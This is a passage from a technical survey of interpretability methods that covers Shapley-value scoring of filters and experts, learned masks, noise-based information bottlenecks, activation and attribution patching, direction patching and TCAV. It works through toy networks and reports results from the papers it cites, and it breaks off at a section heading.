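Conductance instead raises both units together along the path (2α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. Their sum, 3α, passes the threshold of 1 when α = 1/3. The gradient for each unit is 0 before that point and 1 after it, so its average is 2/3. Multiplying this average by each unit's change gives 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 for z₁ and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for z₂.

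Both pairs of scores add up to 2. The Shapley value gives z₁ more credit because only z₁ can pass the threshold alone. Conductance doesn't measure either unit's effect alone, so it divides the credit two to one, in proportion to how far the units moved. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) explains that Shapley values with a fixed baseline depend only on the function's values at the corners, where each unit has either its baseline value or its actual one.

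*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) identifies Integrated Gradients with another rule from economics, the Aumann–Shapley method. The method in effect cuts each unit into many thin slices and treats every slice as a separate player. When very many slices are added in random order, about the same fraction of each unit is present at any moment, so nearly every order stays close to the straight path that Integrated Gradients follows. The Aumann–Shapley method and the Shapley value agree for some functions, such as the product z₁ · z₂, which both divide equally between the two units.

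The corners are the relevant states for predicting what happens when someone switches units off. But in a real network, some corners may be states that no input produces. Conductance avoids these states because it changes the input.

### Estimating the values in a large network

Ghorbani and Zou tested their method on Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters. Their algorithm runs through the orders backwards, by removing filters from the intact network:

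1. Draw a random order. Replace the filters by their mean activations in that order, and record the drop in accuracy at each step.
2. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, stop and count all the remaining drops as zero.
3. Use the drops from all rounds so far to compute a confidence interval for each filter's average. In the next round, measure only filters whose interval contains the k-th highest estimate, because the others are already clearly inside or outside the top k. Finish when no filter needs more samples.

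Removing about 10% of the filters at random ruined Inception-v3's performance, so the second step skips more than 90% of the measurements. Ghorbani and Zou tested the third step on SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier with 2,976 filters. To find the top 100, they needed 8.7% as many samples as with plain random sampling, and the scores from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

They scored Inception-v3's filters on half of a set of 50,000 photographs and tested the ranking on the other half. Removing the top 10 filters reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. With the top 30 removed, the network did no better than guessing. When filters were chosen by conductance instead, about twice as many had to be removed to have the same effect.

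The measure V can also be accuracy on a single class. For dumbbells, one of the critical filters responded to the shape of a dumbbell and another to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells. For carousels, removing the 20 filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy to 8%, while removing the 20 with the highest conductance cut it to 40%. Each class had 25 test images, so each image accounted for 4 percentage points of accuracy.

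These comparisons give Shapley values an advantage because they measure the effect of removal on accuracy, as the test does, whereas conductance measures contributions to the score of the predicted class. The comparison with single-filter ablation is fairer because both methods use the same measure of performance, and there too the sets of filters chosen by Shapley value were generally more damaging.

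### Finding filters that do harm

A filter's Shapley value is negative if the filter lowers performance on average. Ghorbani and Zou used negative values to study bias in a SqueezeNet trained to classify faces as male or female. The network was 98% accurate on test photographs from its own dataset, but only 54.7% accurate on Black women in PPB, a set of photographs that represents Black and white women and men equally. They computed each filter's Shapley value for accuracy on half of PPB, removed the filters with the most negative values, and tested the network on the other half.

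Accuracy on Black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original dataset fell slightly. With conductance, they removed 105 filters, many more than with Shapley values, and average accuracy reached only 88.7%. Because they measured average accuracy rather than the gap between groups, the method could miss a filter that helps one group at the expense of another.

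In another experiment, they scored filters by how much they helped an attacker who makes invisible changes to an image to force a chosen wrong label. Removing the top 16 filters reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also reduced accuracy on normal images from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knows which filters are missing can still design a new attack. The rank correlation between these scores and the scores for ordinary accuracy was only 0.3, so a filter can matter much more for one behaviour than for another.

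### Damaged networks and computing costs

In a random order, a filter is equally likely to come at any point. Since Inception-v3 stops working after losing about 1,700 filters, roughly nine tenths of the drops averaged for each filter count as zero. The rest come from networks that lack up to 1,700 other filters. A Shapley value therefore mostly describes how much a filter matters when hundreds of others are missing. With so many filters fixed at their means, part of each drop may also come from spoofing.

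The top of the ranking is still useful, because the removal tests started from the intact network, where the top 20 filters clearly mattered. The rest of the ranking is less certain. The algorithm is designed to find the top 100 filters, not to rank the thousands of others. An accuracy of 0.74 divided among 17,216 filters is about 0.00004 each, less than half the 0.0001 error the algorithm allows.

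The computation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report that conductance took about as long, 19 hours, but they computed it separately for each filter. With the faster formula from Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, scoring every filter in a layer would take only about 5,000 backward passes for 100 images with 50 steps each.

Scoring fewer, larger units can make Shapley values practical to compute. Dixit and colleagues studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight blocks called experts in each of its 32 layers. In each layer, a router sends each token through two of the eight. Scoring all 256 experts on nine tasks, using 1,000 random orders of the experts, took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

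One expert in the first layer stood out on every kind of task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer together made little difference. Dixit and colleagues then tested the experts' scores from plain arithmetic on school mathematics word problems, where the model got about 65% right. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-scoring expert lowered it by about as much. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced accuracy to zero. The scores were therefore also useful for harder problems than those used to compute them.

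Whether a few units dominate also depends on training. In small digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons, Dixit and colleagues found that removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to 50% after ordinary training. After training with a penalty on large weights, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 instead did not reduce it at all.

### Learning which channels to keep

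Instead of averaging over many combinations, one can search for a small set of units that is enough to produce the output. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, do this for the channels, or filters, of one hidden layer. They multiply each channel by a mask value, where 1 keeps the channel and 0 removes it, and solve

m = the mask with exactly a ones that gives the highest g(m ⊙ z),

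where m ⊙ z is the layer after masking. Gradient methods need values that can change smoothly, so they allow anything between 0 and 1. They then sort the mask values and penalise their distance from the desired list, which has a run of zeros followed by a ones. This avoids having to balance the size of the mask against the size of the output.

Fong and colleagues repeated the search, letting the mask keep more channels each time, until the class score was at least as high as in the unaltered network. In one example from the classifier GoogLeNet, 25 of a layer's 528 channels were enough. In principle, this also shows that no smaller set would be enough, but gradient methods may miss the best mask, and they tried 20 and 25 channels but nothing in between.

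They also describe the opposite search, for a small set whose removal destroys the output. Together, the two searches distinguish the either-or network from the both-needed network, which Shapley values cannot do.

| Network at (1, 1) | Shapley values | Smallest set that keeps the output at 1 or more | Smallest set whose removal brings it to 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | 2, −2, 1 | z₁ alone, or z₃ alone | z₁ alone, or z₃ alone |
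| Either-or | ½, ½ | either unit | both units |
| Both-needed | ½, ½ | both units | either unit |

A mask shows that a particular set of units works together, which a list of individual scores can't guarantee. The five highest-scoring units might all carry the same signal and lack another that the output requires. But a mask doesn't show how much each unit contributes, and there may be several equally good masks. In the either-or network, the search for a sufficient set keeps one unit and drops the other, although the two are identical.

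Masks that maximise a class score also tend to drop evidence against the class. In the cancelling network, keeping only z₁ doubles the output from 1 to 2. To explain the original output, it is better to use a mask that reproduces that output than one that maximises it.

### Masks that create a different computation

A mask can be misleading even if it reproduces the output exactly. In a ReLU network, an active neuron may keep a later neuron at zero. Removing the first neuron can activate the second, and the masked network's output may then depend on a neuron that played no part in the original prediction.

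In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) looked for sets containing 10% of the neurons in the image classifier VGG-16 that preserved its response to a given photograph. They then measured how many of the selected neurons had been inactive in the original run. As a worst case, they wrote a search procedure that never removed inactive neurons, and about 69% of the neurons it selected had been inactive. With an existing method that learns a mask by gradient descent, the share was about 8% when every neuron started fully switched on, and higher when the mask started from random values.

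Fong and colleagues' masks avoid the problem in the layer they act on, because an inactive ReLU channel stays at zero whatever its mask value, but neurons in later layers can still switch on. Similarly, Khakzar and colleagues prove that an inactive neuron's Shapley value is zero if one removes only neurons in its own layer and replaces them with zero. The proof does not cover Ghorbani and Zou's method, which removes filters from all layers and replaces them with their means.

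Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing neurons by their individual contributions instead, using either gradients accumulated from zero or gradient times activation. An earlier paper, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019), found that removing the lowest-scoring half of the neurons for a given image left the output unchanged. Inactive neurons score zero, so they are removed first. However, gradient times activation also scores both units of the either-or network zero, and removing both would destroy the output.

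### Adding noise and counting bits

A mask can also let part of a unit's signal through. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, mix each activation z with random noise ε:

z̃ = λz + (1 − λ)ε

The noise has the same mean and standard deviation as the unit's activations across a dataset. When λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and when λ = 0 only noise remains. For each photograph, they adjust all the λ values together to minimise

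classification loss + β × information passed,

where a larger β means more noise. They start with almost no noise and make ten adjustments, each based on ten noisy copies of the photograph, so one explanation takes about 100 runs of the network.

They measure the information by how far the distribution of z̃ is from pure noise. If r is the activation's distance from its mean in standard deviations, this comes to

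bits = [−ln(1 − λ) + ½((1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1)] / ln 2

With λ = ½, an activation at its mean passes about 0.46 bits, while one that is two standard deviations away passes about 1.18. With λ = 0, both pass nothing. The scores are in bits, a unit that has the same meaning in different networks, unlike a change in a class score.

The formula treats the units as independent, so it counts information twice if two units carry the same signal. On average over inputs, the total can therefore be too high but not too low, so Schulz and colleagues can guarantee that the network doesn't need a region with zero bits to classify the image correctly. They add that the network may still use that region when there is no noise. If a photograph contains two dogs, for example, the method may discard one, as a mask drops one unit of the either-or network.

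To draw a heatmap over the photograph, they add up the bits of all the channels at each position. In one test, if a box around the object contained *n* pixels, they took the *n* highest-scoring pixels and counted how many fell inside the box. For ResNet-50, 62% did, compared with 47% for the best earlier method. This is evidence about image regions, not channels, and a network might rely on the background outside the box. Adding up the same bits over all positions within a channel would give a score for that channel.

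*IBCircuit* (2026) applies the idea to the components of language models. It learns how much noise to add to each component while preserving performance on a task, and the components that receive the least noise form the circuit. It adjusts all the noise levels together, so it does not have to test components one at a time.

### Shapley values and masks in continual learning

Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, compare the two approaches in continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in sequence and tends to lose its ability to do the earlier ones. After every task, they estimate each filter's Shapley value using Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm, then freeze the weights of the highest-scoring filters. Later tasks can use these filters but not change them.

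They compared this with WSN, which learns a mask for each task. Both methods completely prevented forgetting when the network was told which task each image belonged to. On ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, average accuracy was 79.8% with Shapley values and 64.0% with WSN when each could use half the network for a task, and 71.7% and 59.7% when each could use only 3%. Vahedifar and colleagues attribute the difference to the better choice of filters. But WSN selects individual weights rather than whole filters, so the methods differ in more than how they measure importance.

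On ten tasks from the much larger ImageNet, with no information about which task an image came from, accuracy was 41.3%, compared with 38.4% for the best other method that stores no old images. The paper's table of computing requirements lists 39.4% for what appears to be the same experiment, which would reduce the lead to one point. Training took 47 hours, compared with 38 for the other method. Vahedifar and colleagues also tried to compute exact Shapley values on a small dataset of handwritten digits. After a week on four graphics processors, the calculation was 30% complete.

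## Copying activations between two runs: causal mediation and activation patching

Replacing "key" with "keys" in a prompt changes many activations at once, and the change in the output is their combined effect. Activation patching separates these effects. The researcher runs the network on both prompts, then repeats one run with a single activation copied from the other. Any change in the output must come from that activation, because the researcher changed nothing else directly. Ablation also replaces an activation's value, but patching uses the value the activation takes on a particular alternative input.

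### Total, direct and indirect effects

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies it to language models and explains it with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Some patients take aspirin in response, which also affects their health. The drug's indirect effect on health is the part that goes through the aspirin, and its direct effect is the rest. In a network, changing the input's words corresponds to taking the drug, and a hidden unit corresponds to the aspirin.

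Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one, with activations z and z′. For unit j,

total effect = f(x′) − f(x)

indirect effect = g(z with unit j set to z′ⱼ) − g(z)

direct effect = g(z′ with unit j set to zⱼ) − g(z)

The indirect effect comes from changing unit j alone, and the direct effect from changing everything in the layer except unit j. (In the studies of compensation after ablation, "direct effect" had another meaning, the amount that a component itself adds to a logit.)

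In one example from Vig and colleagues, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Vig and colleagues measure effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and give the neuron the value it has when the word is "man".

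In the cancelling network, which outputs 2z₁ − 2z₂ + z₃, take (1, 1) as the original input and (0, 1) as the altered one:

| Copied from the altered run | z₁, z₂, z₃ | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | |
| z₁ | 0, 1, 1 | −1 | −2 |
| z₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 3 | +2 |
| z₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The total effect is 0, but copying the units one at a time reveals two large effects that cancel. Patching can still put a network in a state that no input produces, such as the mixed state (0, 1, 1), even though the network itself computes each copied value.

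The output depends on z₃, but patching z₃ has an effect of 0 because x₂ is the same in both inputs. Patching detects only features that respond to the difference between the two inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Copying activations between these prompts can locate components that distinguish the two people, but not components that encode that the answer should be a country.

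Individual effects need not add up to the joint effect. In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues measured indirect effects for single neurons that summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They conclude that the neurons amplify one another. Some of the gap may come from measuring each effect as the relative change in a ratio. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, which is an effect of 3. For attention heads, which Vig and colleagues tested on different sentences, the sum was within about 11% of the joint effect in every GPT-2 model. In GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

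### Copying into the clean run or the altered run

In the examples above, activations from the altered run go into the original run, which researchers call the clean run. One can also copy a clean activation into the altered run and check whether it restores the output. The either-or and both-needed networks, with clean input (1, 1) and altered input (0, 0), show why the direction matters:

| Network | Clean output | Altered output | Clean run with altered z₁ | Altered run with clean z₁ |
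|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or | 1 | 0 | min(1, 0 + 1) = 1 | min(1, 1 + 0) = 1 |
| Both-needed | 1 | 0 | max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0 | max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe copying an altered activation into the clean run, or "noising", as a test of whether the activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour. Copying a clean activation into the altered run, or "denoising", tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In the either-or network, noising z₁ leaves the clean output unchanged, but denoising z₁ fully restores it. In the both-needed network, noising z₁ destroys the clean output, and denoising z₁ restores none of it.

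A component can be sufficient in this sense and still depend on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Copying the neuron's clean value into a run on random words is enough to restore "Prize", because that value already reflects both words and the head's output. Copying only the head's clean output does not restore "Prize", because the word "Peace" is still missing. Noising, by contrast, identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

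The difference between the two directions has a formula. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that

loss in the clean run = gain in the altered run + interaction,

where

interaction = f(x) − g(z with unit j altered) − g(z′ with unit j clean) + f(x′).

For z₁, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the either-or network and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 in the both-needed network. The sign of the interaction distinguishes units that can replace each other from units that require each other. A Shapley value cannot make this distinction. With two units, it is the average of the loss and the gain, which is ½ in both networks.

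Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of how far the component moves between the runs, how far everything that bypasses it moves, and how sharply the later layers curve. Similar prompts should therefore give similar results in both directions. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of attention heads had a correlation of 0.996 for choosing singular or plural verbs, where the prompts differ in one word. For name completion, the correlation was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for unrelated names was 0.15.

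Each direction of patching misses some of the heads that researchers had already identified in GPT-2 small. Backup heads score low in the clean run because the main name-copying heads are still working. Heads that detect a repeated name score close to zero in the altered run because they affect the answer only through other heads that still have altered inputs.

Even using both directions doesn't show how two particular components affect each other. Suppose an earlier head has output a, with clean value a₀, and a later head has output b, which follows the rule b = ma + c. Copying into the earlier head lets the later one recompute, so b still obeys the rule. Copying into the later head leaves a at a₀. The term

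(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero in both experiments, so one can add any multiple of it to a description of the later layers without changing what the description predicts for them. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, use this argument to show that patching one component at a time can miss an interaction, whatever its size. It resembles the argument by Guo and colleagues about unobserved directions.

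The remedy is to measure the later head's effect twice, first with the earlier head's output clean and then with it altered, which takes four runs. Kadu and colleagues tried this on two heads in GPT-2 small: an earlier head that steers the later one away from the repeated name, and a later head that copies the correct name to the output. When they set the later head's output by hand, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A test on 24 new prompts gave similarly small changes. They call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The result does not contradict the low correlations above, which concern each head's interaction with everything that bypasses it.

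### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find out where a language model retrieves facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and ran each one three ways:

1. In the clean run, they recorded all the activations.
2. In the altered run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually gave a wrong answer.
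3. In the patched run, they kept the noise but restored the clean value of one activation.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 for only the last token of the subject brought back 8.7 points. Restoring activations just before the answer, in the last layers, also had a strong effect, but this is less surprising because most of the computation is already complete there.

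Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They then restored the residual stream while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not have this effect. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

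The strength of this evidence depends on the noise. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the MLP experiment with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with another of the same length instead of adding noise. For example, "The Colosseum" replaced "The Eiffel Tower". The peak in the middle layers was no longer prominent, whereas with noise it was two to five times as high.

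Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. On name completion in GPT-2 small, the name-copying heads normally give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When they replaced the repeated name with the other one, the heads showed the same attention pattern with the names swapped. When they added noise instead, the heads divided their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the activations of the heads that normally direct the name-copying heads recovered the whole difference between the two names' logits after a replacement, but only 49% of it after noise. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacing tokens gave sharper peaks than adding noise.

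Restoring several adjacent layers at once also produces sharper peaks. Meng and colleagues did this for MLP blocks and attention layers because single layers had small effects. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect of restoring three, five or ten MLP layers with the sum of their separate effects, and found that the joint effect's peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum's. A group of layers may have an effect together that none has alone, as in the both-needed network, so a peak for a group is not evidence about the layer at its centre.

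Li and Janson repeated the tracing with their optimal-ablation method, which replaces the subject with a constant instead of adding noise. They measured the share of the lost probability that each patch recovered. For attention at the last token of the prompt, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For groups of five layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Restoring layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovered over 8%.

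Some of the increase at the peak may come from the method, because Li and Janson adjusted the constant to recover as much of the probability as possible. This would not explain why other layers fell close to zero. The clearest differences are also in attention at the end of the prompt, so they better support the claim that attention carries the answer there than the claim that middle MLP blocks store it.

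### Choosing the altered prompt and the output score

Different alterations of a prompt test for different features. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre to find where the model processes the landmark, or translating the prompt into Italian to find where it processes the language. They also suggest comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" to find where the model selects between two facts about the same building.

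The choice of which words to alter can determine whether patching finds well-known components. In name completion, Zhang and Nanda usually found only one of the three main name-copying heads when they altered the second mention of the repeated name. When they altered the first mention and the other name instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring what a component tracks. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend altering everything the circuit should respond to and checking that the behaviour persists when all components outside the circuit have altered activations.

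Patching can miss components that make the right answer less likely if the output is scored by probability, because probability cannot fall below zero. After one of Zhang and Nanda's alterations, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one head that is known to reduce the correct answer's score lowered the probability by only 0.022, too little for their detection threshold. They did detect the head when they used the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one and has no such lower limit.

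The finding that GPT-2 XL handles facts mainly at the last subject token also depends partly on the score. With subject replacement, Zhang and Nanda found that the patching effects at the last subject token added up to 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference.

Logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model can look like a partial repair. An altered prompt usually makes the wrong answer very likely, and the damage can lower that answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. They still prefer the logit difference for exploratory work, because components add to logits directly and the difference is unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally.

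### Attribution patching

Exact patching requires a separate run for every component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching approximates all these runs with gradients. If copying changes activation zⱼ by δⱼ = z′ⱼ − zⱼ, the change in the output to first order is

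g(z with unit j set to z′ⱼ) − g(z) ≈ δⱼ × ∂g/∂zⱼ,

with the derivative taken in the clean run. Two ordinary runs supply every δⱼ, and one backward pass supplies every derivative. The result is gradient times change from baseline, where the baseline is the altered run.

The approximation gives exactly −2, +2 and 0 for the units of the cancelling network. But like any method that uses the gradient at a single point, it gives 0 where the output is flat, even if the full change would have a large effect.

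Attention heads often cause this problem. A head compares a list of numbers at the current position, called the query, with a list at each position it can read from, called a key. It then turns the comparison scores into attention weights that add up to 1. With two positions whose scores differ by 10, the higher-scoring one gets a weight of 0.99995. A patch that reverses the difference lowers this weight by almost 1, while the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.0009. Kramár and colleagues therefore calculate the new attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the layers after that:

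estimate = Σ (new weight − old weight) × ∂(output)/∂(weight)

For all queries and keys together, this costs less than two additional runs of the model.

Their other fix is for effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component changes the output by +10 directly and by −9 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the second part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer removes part of the cancellation, so the component is less likely to score close to zero. The average no longer estimates the net effect, but it can be used to choose which components to test with exact patching.

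Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from one run to the other, is a more general fix than a single gradient. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compares it with ordinary attribution patching as a way to find circuits, defined as sets of connections between components. In a test on singular and plural verbs, attribution patching apparently missed a crucial connection, from the input to the first MLP block, and its circuit reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. The circuit from Integrated Gradients worked well, although at that size it overlapped less with the circuit from exact patching than the attribution patching circuit did. A method can therefore agree with exact patching on most connections and still miss one that the behaviour depends on.

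A different approach is to calculate the leading part of the error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, extend the approximation by one term:

change in output ≈ δ · ∇g + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ lists the changes in all the numbers that make up the component, ∇g lists the corresponding gradients, and H is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradients change. If the output is z² and z rises from 1 to 3, the true change is 8. The gradient term gives 2 × 2 = 4, and the second-order term gives ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. One more backward pass computes the second-order term without building all of H. This term does not help where the output is flat around the starting point, because the second derivative is also zero there. The method therefore depends on the smooth nonlinear functions that most transformers use.

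When the activations change a lot, the correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also divide the change into K equal steps and apply the correction at each one. Under their smoothness assumption, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². The table shows average errors for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

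| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | Second-order term, 5 steps | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

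With five steps, the second-order method is about as accurate as Integrated Gradients and takes the same amount of computation. Zhang and Wang did not run Integrated Gradients on the 8-billion-parameter model because they estimated that it would take 25 days of GPU time per task. That estimate assumes a separate path for each head. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses a version that moves all the components together, which takes less computation. On factual recall, where the altered prompt contained a random token, no method had an error below about 32% in any of the five models Zhang and Wang tested.

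The size of the second-order term compared with the first-order estimate also serves as a warning:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |δ · ∇g|)

In tests on Pythia-410M, checking every component with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. This threshold flagged 40% of all components, and about two thirds of those were false alarms. One head in GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest true effect on name completion, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its R was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

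Attribution patching predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. When Guo and colleagues switched off individual sparse autoencoder latents in four language models, gradients correctly predicted the sign of the change in 91% to 97% of the cases where the output changed.

### Patching a direction

Researchers also copy the value of a direction, since a concept may not correspond to any single unit. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activations are

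z + (v·z′ − v·z) v,

which changes the value along v and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output as if it had changed a feature, while working through a pathway that is normally dormant.

For example, take a network with activations z₁ = x, z₂ = 0 and z₃ = x, and output 2z₂ + z₃. The output always equals x, and x affects it only through z₃, because z₂ is zero for every input and the output does not depend on z₁. Let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which points equally along z₁ and z₂. Copying the component along v from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0 changes the activations from (0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0). The output becomes 2 × ½ + 0 = 1, the same as if x had been changed to 1. This happens because the component along v varies with x only through z₁, which has no effect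 on the output, but patching that component also changes z₂, which does affect the output and is zero in every unpatched run.

The patch does control the output, so it could still be useful for steering, but it doesn't show that the network normally uses v to represent x. A search for the direction with the strongest patching effect can find such a combination because it rewards any direction that produces the right output. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching directions needs additional evidence, though they don't reject it altogether.

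Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitively correct explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. An irrelevant component is not enough to discredit a direction, as a second small network shows. Let z₁ = z₂ = x, with output z₂. The direction (1, 1)/√2 includes z₁, which has no effect on the output, but z₂ carries x on ordinary inputs. Copying z₂ alone from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, whereas copying z₂ alone in the first network changes nothing.

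## Scoring directions that stand for human concepts

A researcher has to choose a direction before patching it. Someone testing whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras may find no single unit that measures stripes. Suppose z₁ is the amount of stripes in a picture plus the amount of dots, and z₂ is stripes minus dots. Neither unit measures stripes alone, but the direction ½z₁ + ½z₂ does. The linear representation hypothesis assumes that such directions are common. As *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) puts it, language models encode concepts as directions, and the activations' value along a direction reflects the strength of the concept.

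### Testing with concept activation vectors

TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, learns the direction from examples. For stripes and zebras it works as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one hidden layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The vector v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
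4. For each zebra photograph x, compute the derivative of the zebra logit along v: S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

A score near 1 means a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for almost every zebra photograph, while a score near 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, which may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. Yeh and colleagues' review describes another test, which compares the score with those of fake concepts made from random pictures. Neither test measures how large the effect is. With 500 runs, an average only slightly above 0.5 can pass, and since TCAV counts only signs, a concept with a tiny positive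 effect on every photograph scores 1.

In two image classifiers from Google, red was important for recognizing fire engines and stripes for zebras, but the concept "female" was relevant to aprons. Thirty pictures of arms were enough to show that arms mattered for dumbbells. This fits Ghorbani and Zou's later finding that a filter critical for recognizing dumbbells responds to people with visible arms. In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm typical of a more severe grade had a fairly high score for the mild grade. The model did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones.

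To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. For one network the captions were always right, and for the others random words replaced some or all of them. The researchers estimated how much each network relied on the picture by measuring its accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture concept always had a high TCAV score. For cucumbers, networks trained with less dependable captions relied more on the picture, and the picture concept had a higher score.

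Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people heatmaps of important pixels for some of these networks. From the heatmaps, people correctly identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yeh and colleagues write in their review that people almost always succeeded with TCAV scores, but the original paper reports no such test. The caption experiment is encouraging but small, and TCAV failed a similar test by Goyal and colleagues that used coloured bars.

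### When the derivative misleads

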